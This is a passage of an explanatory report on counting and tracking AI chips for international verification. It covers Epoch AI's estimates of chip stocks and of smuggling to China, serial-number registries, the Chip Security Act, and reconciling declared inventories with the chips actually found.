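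Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, starting with estimated chip sales, calculating how many wafers and how much memory those chips needed, and comparing the result with supply. If the chips would have needed more memory than the world produced, the sales estimate must be wrong. Chips usually reach buyers weeks or months after the factory used the parts, so Epoch AI assigns the parts to an earlier period than the sales.

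Estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 give some idea of how well outsiders can count a company's chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them, mainly from satellite images of two large campuses, company statements and assumptions about the campuses' share of the total. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had used packaging allocations at TSMC to forecast production of 1.1 million for 2025, which fits the disclosed total once earlier chips are added. In this one case, the packaging data gave a closer estimate than the campus data.

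### Counting from sales

Publicly traded companies have to report their revenue, and dividing a chipmaker's revenue by the price per chip gives an estimate of how many chips it sold. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware and related products was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that H100s and H200s sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each in 2024. If Nvidia had sold nothing else, it would have shipped between 3.2 and 4.1 million of them. But it also sold cheaper chips to China and the first chips of a more expensive generation, so Epoch AI also has to estimate the mix. It draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

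In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. For the same period the model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only 2% below Huang's because its higher Hopper count partly offsets its lower Blackwell count. In computing power the model is roughly 7% low, a shortfall of 850,000 H100e, because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. Huang's rounding may explain some of the difference.

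Google's chip count is harder to estimate because Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI starts with the AI revenue of Broadcom, Google's supplier, and subtracts networking equipment and sales to other customers. That leaves about $12 billion of spending on TPUs in 2025. Epoch AI then estimates the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. It gets about $12,000 for the v7, the newest TPU in the model, but another research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

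Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives intervals for individual chips and quarters that mostly span a factor of about two. Its world total through the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e, of which more than 10 million were sold in 2025. The total leaves out several smaller makers, such as Cerebras and Microsoft's in-house programme, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's stock. It also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or gone out of service.

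The total is already well out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the stock would have reached roughly 30 million H100e by the middle of 2026, with more than 1.5 million arriving every month. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest sites represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, which would imply a total of 44 million. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so that total is probably too high. With growth this fast, an estimate and a declaration with cut-off dates a month apart could disagree substantially even if both were correct.

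### Assigning chips to owners

A world total is of little use for checking one party's list, so the next step is to estimate who bought the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its five largest customers account for a little over half of its data-center revenue. These are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centers: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the purchases among the five, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that figure had stayed fixed, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the figure to about 13%.

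The cloud company CoreWeave's chip count is easier to estimate because the company discloses more. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, which is 1,472 watts for each added GPU. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips using similar watts-per-GPU figures for newer models. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 811,000 to 866,000. To test the estimate, it calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.93 billion in rent during the year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. A government laboratory or a private company may not publish any of these figures.

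Customs records can help assign chips to countries. One country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports, much as the shipper's figure for a drum of uranium should match the receiver's. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, at the value per chip in the largest smuggling case Epoch AI has studied. But customs officers record servers by value, and a server may not contain AI chips, so the records support a suspicion of smuggling but don't show how many chips were smuggled.

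Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to ask how much compute has no known owner. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million "chips" to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million belong to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

These figures are in H100e rather than numbers of chips. Epoch AI puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million H100e. The Chinese figure of 1.12 million can't be a count of all the chips in China, because Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, produced about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. In computing power, Huawei's output comes to about 710,000 H100e. Nvidia's official sales to China add about 400,000, for a total of 1.11 million H100e, close to the 1.12 million figure.

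The mistake matters when inspectors look for hardware, because the 3.36 million H100e with other owners could be 3.36 million H100s or about 1.3 million GB200s. Epoch AI thinks most of this hardware belongs to smaller cloud companies and the rest to government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories, so listing it under other owners is not a sign that it is hidden. The label "China" also covers every buyer in the country, so it doesn't help someone check a single Chinese company's list.

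### China's own chips

For Huawei, Epoch AI had to rely on outside analysts, who disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that in 2025 Huawei would make 152,000 of its older 910B chip and 653,000 of the stronger 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department projected only 200,000 for all of Huawei's AI chips. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, these projections amount to about 550,000 H100e, about 390,000 H100e and at most 150,000 H100e, respectively.

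Epoch AI followed SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed. That is reasonable, but it understates the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, assumes that SemiAnalysis is roughly right, and the figures from Bernstein and the Commerce Department both fall outside it.

Imported parts may explain some of the disagreement. Until the United States tightened its export rules, Huawei bought processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad, and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If Huawei still has dies and memory in storage, an estimate based on the output of Chinese factories will miss the chips it assembles from them. A count of finished chips would also leave out the stored parts, which could become working chips a few months after the handover. A declaration should therefore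 probably list unpackaged dies and high-bandwidth memory as well as finished chips.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is publicly listed, and its annual report provides much of the data needed for an estimate. The company reported making 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436. After removing some small chips meant for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, equivalent to only about 29,000 H100e. An estimate based on sales would miss the roughly 10,000 units that Cambricon made but didn't sell, but a physical inventory should include them.

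### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. A declaring party could easily leave smuggled chips off its declaration because they need not appear in any official Chinese purchase record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute reached China this way by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate of the total from diversions and another from sales.

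On the diversion side, it collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100e. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other shipments have escaped notice altogether. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$S = \frac{A\,r}{d}$$

where $A$ is the alleged amount, $r$ the share of it that really arrived and $d$ the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median for $S$ on this side is 530,000 H100e and its median for $d$ is 25%, which implies that $r$ is about 47%. Now keep $r$ fixed and change only the detection rate. If investigators have caught 10% of the smuggling, the total is about 1.3 million H100e. If they have caught 80%, it is about 170,000. Epoch AI's interval for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this one assumption produces most of its width.

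The evidence for the detection rate is thin. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that smugglers are easier to detect than to intercept, since one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the rate is nearer to 10% or 80%, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the available evidence can't settle this.

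Epoch AI estimated the resale side by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters can find these dealers because selling the chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It generally assumes that each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, it gets a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

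Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion, and got a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower than the range from either side because high draws from one are often averaged with low draws from the other. The two sides are not fully independent, since some of the same cases and newspaper investigations appear in both, so the narrower range is less reassuring.

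There are two main alternatives to this estimate. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk extended their figure to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
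| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Over the two years combined, Epoch AI's count of chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100e is 47% higher because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the powerful Blackwell chips. The agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for the resale part of its own. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips. This looks like Epoch AI's count of chips, but a reader who compared it with 660,000 could mistake it for a separate, lower estimate.

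Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia sold them to somebody. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they are already among the 3.36 million H100e with other owners. If China's expected total goes up by 660,000, the total for those other owners has to come down by the same amount, or an international body will expect the same chips from two places.

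### How the errors add up

Combining Epoch AI's figures gives a rough expected total of AI chips in China at the end of 2025. The table treats Nvidia's official sales as exact, though they aren't, and leaves out Cambricon and AMD because their chip counts are small.

| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, official sales | 400,000 | taken as exact |
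| Huawei, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 |
| Total | 1,770,000 | about 1,390,000–2,720,000 |

Adding all the low ends and then all the high ends would exaggerate the range, because independent errors rarely all point the same way. The usual approximation is to square the distances from the central estimates, add them and take the square root. Upwards, the distances are 60,000, 90,000 and 940,000, so

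$$\sqrt{60^2 + 90^2 + 940^2} \approx 946 \text{ thousand H100e}$$

The same calculation downwards gives 382,000. Uncertainty about smuggling accounts for nearly all of the range. Knowing Huawei's output exactly would narrow the range by less than 20,000 H100e, if the intervals for Huawei are right. If Bernstein is right instead, the central estimate falls by about 140,000. If the Commerce Department's figure covers everything, the estimate falls by at least 380,000.

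The range for China is about 1.3 million H100e wide. That is more than two and a half times the size of the data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world, which Epoch AI estimates held about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. If China declared 1.4 million H100e when the true total was 1.77 million, it would omit 370,000 H100e, but the declaration would still fall inside the range and the receiving party would have no grounds for calling it false. A declaration of 1.1 million would fall well outside the range. It would also be close to the total for official purchases and Huawei's output alone, so the receiving party would naturally ask about the smuggled chips.

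More recently, Bogaart and colleagues reported that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. In the earlier ownership data, China's share was just over 5%, or about 9% after adding the median estimate for smuggling. But the newer figures cover later sales and count chips by where they went, regardless of who owns them, so neither set of figures can be used to check the other.

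The errors are large outside China too. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, slightly wider than the range for all of China. It is much narrower relative to the size of the estimate, and the uncertainty would be far easier to resolve, since Google and Broadcom both know how many TPUs Broadcom has supplied to Google.

### What the sales ledgers would settle

A government with access to the manufacturers' records would not have to guess prices or product mix. Nvidia's records would show how many of each model it had shipped, and Broadcom's would show the same for TPUs. They would also show how many chips were unsold, which matters because Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. TSMC and the memory makers could provide an independent check on these figures. Their older records would also put an upper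 limit on how many imported dies and how much imported memory Huawei could have stored.

The ledgers are weaker on where the chips went next. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, and it records the revenue when it delivers to them. About a fifth of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Using purchase orders and other sources, Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-center part of this revenue was tied to end customers in the United States and Europe. The server builders' own ledgers would show the next sale. Complete access to them would give investigators a list of buyers to visit, but a smuggler's front company would look like an ordinary customer, so the ledgers still wouldn't reveal the detection rate on which the smuggling estimate depends.

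Access to records would also be uneven. The US government can compel Nvidia to hand over its records and could ask Taiwan and South Korea for help with TSMC and most of the memory makers. It can't see the production records of Huawei, or of the Chinese factories that supply Huawei, without Beijing's consent. If China is the declaring party, those records come from the side under inspection, so they need checking as much as the declaration does.

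Tracking chips from the day they are made is much easier than reconstructing where they went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, although they set aside legal and commercial obstacles. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a system that began in January 2027 would cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028. The rest would be about 45 million H100e of older chips, including all those smuggled before tracking began.

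## What would a serial-number registry record?

A chip registry is a database that records each chip's identity, holder, location and transfers, so that people can follow the chip from the factory to a monitored site. Each chip needs an identifier that distinguishes it from others of the same model. Most of these identifiers already exist, because manufacturers need them for quality control and warranty claims. But nobody yet keeps a shared record of where the chips go after the first sale.

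### The numbers on the hardware

The die is the smallest part with its own number. Chipmakers commonly write this number into the die during testing by burning out microscopic fuses. A workshop has no practical way to rewrite it, but it isn't visible from outside, so reading it takes software and a working chip.

Nvidia's large data-center GPUs usually reach server builders on a module, a circuit board that carries the packaged processor, its memory and power circuitry. Nvidia gives each module a serial number, which appears on a label and is stored in a small memory chip on the board. An administrator can use Nvidia's standard management tool to list these numbers for every GPU in a running server.

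In a standard H100 server, eight modules plug into a baseboard, which has its own serial number. A company such as Dell or Supermicro builds the server around the baseboard and gives the server its own number. That number is also stored in the management controller, a small separate computer that stays on while the main machine is off, so an operator can collect thousands of server numbers over the network. Racks get a number from whoever assembles them, and many operators add their own asset tags.

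| Level | Who assigns the number | How to read it | Effect of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Chipmaker, during testing | Software, with the chip running | Stays with the die, even on a new board |
| Module | Chip designer | Label or software | Changes if a workshop moves the processor to another module |
| Baseboard | Designer or contract manufacturer | Label or management controller | Stays when a module is swapped |
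| Server | Server builder | Label or management controller | Usually stays, even if every GPU inside is new |
| Rack | Assembler or operator | Label or asset database | Stays while servers come and go |

Server numbers are the easiest to collect, but a server can keep its number after someone replaces or steals all eight of its GPUs. A registry would do better to use the module's number as the main entry and pair it with the die's. Inspectors could read the module's number on a chip in a crate, and the pair would no longer match if a workshop had moved the die to another module.

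The registry also needs a rule about what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have two processor dies in one package, and the company has sometimes counted each package as one GPU and sometimes as two. If the declaring party counted packages and the receiving party counted dies, their totals for the same rack would differ by a factor of two.

Google and Amazon number their own chips, and outsiders have little chance of seeing those records. Google's records may be good, since two sources told Reuters that its parent company tracks its TPUs across all its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

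### What goes into each entry

At minimum, a chip's entry would list its module and die numbers, model, server, site, owner and operator. It would also give the chip's status (working, in storage, under repair or destroyed) and the date and source of the last confirmation. For a lab's handover, it should also name the user.

The registry should add new information to a chip's entry without overwriting the old, because an entry that shows only the current holder doesn't help show who had the chip when it disappeared.

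| Event | Who reports it | What changes | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | A new entry | Packaging and memory suppliers |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer, separately | Owner | Each confirms the other |
| Installation | Operator | Server, site, status | Server builder, from its parts list |
| Move | Operator | Site | Carrier or customs office |
| Failure | Operator | Status | Supplier, after testing |
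| Repair | Operator and repairer | Server, status, sometimes module number | Each confirms the other |
| Destruction | Owner | Status | Recycler or a witness |

No event deletes an entry, so the totals have to satisfy

$$N_{\text{issued}} = N_{\text{held}} + N_{\text{destroyed}} + N_{\text{unlocated}}$$

If a manufacturer has issued a million serial numbers, holders confirm 960,000 chips, and recyclers document the destruction of 25,000, then 15,000 chips are unaccounted for. The registry would also show the last known holder of each.

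### One chip's life

Suppose TSMC makes the die for an H100 in 2023. The die gets its number in testing, and the H100 gets its serial number when the die goes onto a module. Nvidia sells the module to a server builder, which puts it in a server with seven others and records which modules went into which server. The record up to this point is probably excellent, because each company will need it if a part turns out to be faulty.

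The builder sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to a cloud company. Their invoices may list only the server's serial number, or just a model and a quantity. The builder's database still links the server to its chips, but the builder may not know who has the server now. Investigators can sometimes find out, as when someone traced a server to Malaysia by its serial number, but regulators have no routine way of doing so. TechSpot reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had no information about where such chips were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues more generally that export controls depend on someone being able to check the end user after the sale, but don't provide a way to do it.

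In 2025 the chip develops a memory fault. The cloud company returns it under warranty and gets a different module. Every slot in the server is full again, so the operator sees nothing missing, while the repaired chip goes to another customer. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips went back each year, the registry would need to record 5,000 exchanges, each affecting two chips. If it missed even a tenth of them, after one year 500 chips listed in the fleet would be absent and 500 chips in the fleet would be unlisted, without any wrongdoing.

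The cloud company retires the server in 2028 and sells it to a broker in a lot of several hundred. The broker cares about the model and whether it works, and may split the lot among buyers in several countries. Most records would probably end with this resale. If the chip eventually goes to a recycler, the certificate may give only a weight, such as two tonnes of shredded electronics, which isn't enough to tell whether a particular H100 was included.

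### False labels and copied numbers

A dishonest holder might pass off a cheaper board as a missing chip, or copy a registered chip's serial number onto an unregistered one so that both appear registered.

Checking serial numbers against the manufacturer's list of issued numbers exposes invented ones and ones that belong to a different model. Copied numbers are harder to detect, but a chip's identity is recorded in several places. Someone who changes the label also has to change the number in the module's memory, and even then the die number and the builder's parts list won't match. A holder who controls the management tool can make it report anything, so inspectors should read at least some chips with software they have brought themselves. A stronger check, which S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes, is to send the chip a cryptographic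 challenge that only a chip with the right secret key can answer.

Duplicates also show up when the same number appears in two places, but spot checks are poor at finding them. Suppose someone has copied $k$ numbers from one declared site to another, and inspectors read a random fraction $f$ of the chips at each. They notice a copy only if they read both twins, so the chance of finding at least one is about

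$$P = 1 - (1 - f^2)^k$$

If a tenth of the chips are read at each site, the chance of finding a duplicate is 63% with 100 copied serial numbers and less than 10% with ten. If both sites submit every number electronically and the lists are genuine, a computer will find all the duplicates in seconds, but it will not detect copies running at an undeclared site.

Serial numbers from scrapped chips are the most attractive to copy because the original chip will never turn up. If the registry records that a chip was destroyed, any later appearance of its number raises an alarm. Without that record, a chip with the copied number looks like an old chip that has finally been found.

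### From the owner directory to the Chip Security Act

The idea of a registry for AI chips goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a chip-owner directory to help governments check whether anyone was breaking rules on large training runs. Inspectors would examine data saved by a sample of chips, so they would need to know which chips existed and who had them.

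Convergence Analysis, a research group, worked out an American version before the 2024 election. BIS would run the registry, manufacturers would register each high-end chip, and later holders would report transfers. Convergence Analysis expected registration by manufacturers to be easy, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for chips on sale. But most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them, so a registry built around two vendors would have missed Google's large stock of TPUs.

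The second step looked harder even then, because American law had no precedent for making one foreign company report its sale to another. Convergence Analysis suggested expanding a rule that extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and threatening to cut off companies that didn't comply, though it expected allies to object.

Congress has considered chip tracking as a way to stop smuggling. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have allowed, but not required, the Commerce Department to keep something close to a registry, recording each chip's location and current end-user using information from companies with export licences.

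The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the annual defense bill, which appears as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center chips, and allows four kinds:

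- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic declarations by a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, provided it controls their operation, repair and disposal;
- location checks by signal timing;
- anything else that the department thinks can show that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country.

The record-keeping clause remained, again with the word "may". The department could now demand information from almost anyone involved in designing, making, selling or physically securing an exported chip, which would fill many of the gaps in the imaginary H100's history. After notifying Congress, the department could also waive any of the requirements if it found that they harmed American competitiveness and national security and that its other powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals.

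The registry's main weakness for a handover is its scope. By its terms, the amendment does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, where most of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up. A party taking over an American lab's domestic chips would get almost nothing from such a record. It would be more useful for checking what the lab had abroad.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version of the Act for making inspections optional and only "periodic". Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, because an operator who knows the date can move hardware before the auditors arrive. Such visits help more with finding extra chips than with noticing missing ones, though a fixed date would also give the operator time to borrow chips to hide a shortfall.

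The Act may soon become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include it and two other chip bills. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support for the chip measures. A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the chair's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. The final wording could differ from the June amendment, and the choice between "may" and "shall" in one clause would make a large difference to a registry.

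Cost is unlikely to prevent a registry. Ten million entries would fit on a laptop, and Congress's budget office estimated that the House bill would cost the government about $12 million over its first several years (CBO, 2026). That would not pay for many inspectors, however, and Convergence Analysis had already described BIS as severely underfunded.

### Nvidia's own record

Nvidia has built something like a partial registry. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers. Nvidia said the software was opt-in and, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, that it contained no kill switch. The software has been free and generally available since May 2026 and includes a check of the hardware's integrity, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

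On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made its location-verification software compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and signal delays, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025. A neocloud could also run the software properly at one site while keeping a second site secret.

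| Design | Who keeps the record | Who must report | Which chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | An inspecting body | Chip owners | Chips for large-scale AI training |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | Manufacturers and later holders | High-end AI chips worldwide |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | Commerce Department, if it chooses | Export licence holders, on demand | Exported AI chips |
| House Rules Committee text, 2026 | Commerce Department, if it chooses | Most of the supply chain, on demand | Exported data-center chips |
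| Fleet Intelligence, 2026 | Nvidia and its customers | Neoclouds outside the US | Nvidia GPUs running the software |

### Is tracking "potentially infeasible"?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March, objecting to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that an earlier letter from the SIA and other industry bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. It adds that Nvidia worries about losing the trust of foreign customers, who might buy elsewhere if they thought the US government was monitoring their hardware.

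The method in dispute is simple in outline. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ in kilometres satisfies

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal go faster. Depending on where the servers are, this is enough to tell which country the chip is in, but not which building.

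Supporters of the Act point out that engineers have already done this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a prototype for the H100 that a small team built in a few weeks from readily available software. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes Nvidia itself calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". It also complains that the trade associations want proof at global scale before they will accept deployment, when only deployment can provide that proof. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies disagreed with the industry's lobbyists and wrote to Congress in favour of the Act, arguing that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

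Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia privately agrees that it could implement chip tracking. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the magazine's report to November 12. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster said its representatives never put anything in writing, so his account is one supporter's memory of a conversation. But Nvidia's decision eighteen days after the report to impose location checks on foreign neoclouds makes his claim easier to believe.

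The association is right that a prototype on an H100 in cooperative hands doesn't show how well the method would work on millions of chips whose holders want to defeat it. But the objection concerns mechanisms on the chip, and the June amendment would let the department accept audits and company declarations instead. It applies even less to a registry, which uses serial numbers already on the hardware. The difficulty there is getting thousands of repairers, brokers and recyclers to report them honestly.

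### Chips sold before the registry

The registry would best start with every serial number the manufacturers have ever issued, each marked as unclaimed. If it covered only new chips, it would leave out all the older hardware. Nvidia and the server builders presumably still have the numbers, at least for chips recent enough to matter. Holders would then get a deadline to claim their chips and report the site and server for each.

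Honest owners would need a reason to register their chips, and a government could provide one by making warranty service or legal resale depend on registration. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further, with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. That would give buyers of new chips a strong reason to register, but the holder of a smuggled H100 could probably avoid the check by declining the software update.

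The Foundation for American Innovation argues that timing checks could in principle locate Nvidia GPUs that have already been exported. This also depends on the holder running the software and keeping the chip connected to the internet. The June amendment's power to verify ownership and location covers any chip that "has been exported", which seems to include chips sold before the law. Its security requirements would also apply to an old chip abroad when it changed hands.

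Suppose Nvidia registered the 4 million Hopper chips that Huang said it had shipped, holders claimed 3.7 million, and recyclers documented the destruction of 100,000. The remaining 200,000 would include smuggled chips, as well as chips that owners had scrapped without reporting it or forgotten in storage. Unlike Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which can't identify individual chips, the registry would give investigators the serial number and first buyer of each unclaimed chip. If half of those chips had gone through the same three distributors, investigators would know to ask those distributors for their invoices.

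## How are the records reconciled with the chips on the floor?

Take an invented example. A country agrees to hand over its AI chips, and the manufacturers' records show that they delivered 1,000,000 chips to it. The country can show 940,000 on the floors of its data centers. It says that it has scrapped 30,000, that 12,000 are under repair or in transit, and that it has re-exported 10,000. The remainder, which a nuclear accountant would call the MUF, is

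$$1{,}000{,}000 - 940{,}000 - 30{,}000 - 12{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 8{,}000$$

The arithmetic is simple. Most of the work is checking the four numbers the country supplied, because the remainder is only as reliable as they are.

Appendix D of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is the most detailed draft of how to collect a country's chips. It deals mainly with finding the chips and putting them under guard, and other proposals cover more of the accounting.

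### The cut-off date and the freeze

The two sides first choose a moment, such as midnight on 1 March, and reconcile every list to it. Without a shared moment, even honest lists would not match. A manufacturer might record a delivery when a pallet leaves its warehouse on 27 February, while the data center records it on arrival on 4 March. One simple rule would count the chips as delivered when they are shipped and as in transit until the data center confirms them. Repair firms and customs offices also have to report what they hold at that moment.

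A country that knew the cut-off date in advance could move chips out beforehand. The advantage would be limited, because the manufacturers' records go back to the first delivery and the country would still have to explain where those chips went. It would have to claim falsely that it had scrapped or exported them, so inspectors should look hardest at chips that it says it scrapped or exported shortly before the cut-off.

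After the cut-off, chips should move as little as possible. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a country to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval from the agreement's Coalition Technical Body, whose inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the country can move chips first and report it afterwards.

A total freeze wouldn't work, because chips fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the country in the example would replace about 1,400 of its 940,000 chips in four months. Technicians could keep replacing failed chips, as long as they lock the old ones in a cage on site until the count is over.

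Appendix D puts the largest clusters first:

| Deadline | Clusters to find | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e | Staff go to the big sites to stop anyone taking chips out, with support from aircraft |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e | Authorities trace sales through server makers, interview builders and technicians, and inspect suspected sites |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e | Owners move smaller clusters into secured facilities, and inspectors accompany the major transfers |
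| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e | Domestic authorities look for what is left |

Large clusters hold most of the chips, are the easiest to find and could train a dangerous model soonest. But starting with them gives the owner of a 200-chip cluster about three months' warning, and Scher and colleagues concede that working in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

The main text of the draft gives each country 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e, but the appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. The parties would probably have to draw up a first balance after 120 days and revise it as they found more clusters.

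### The declaration and the match

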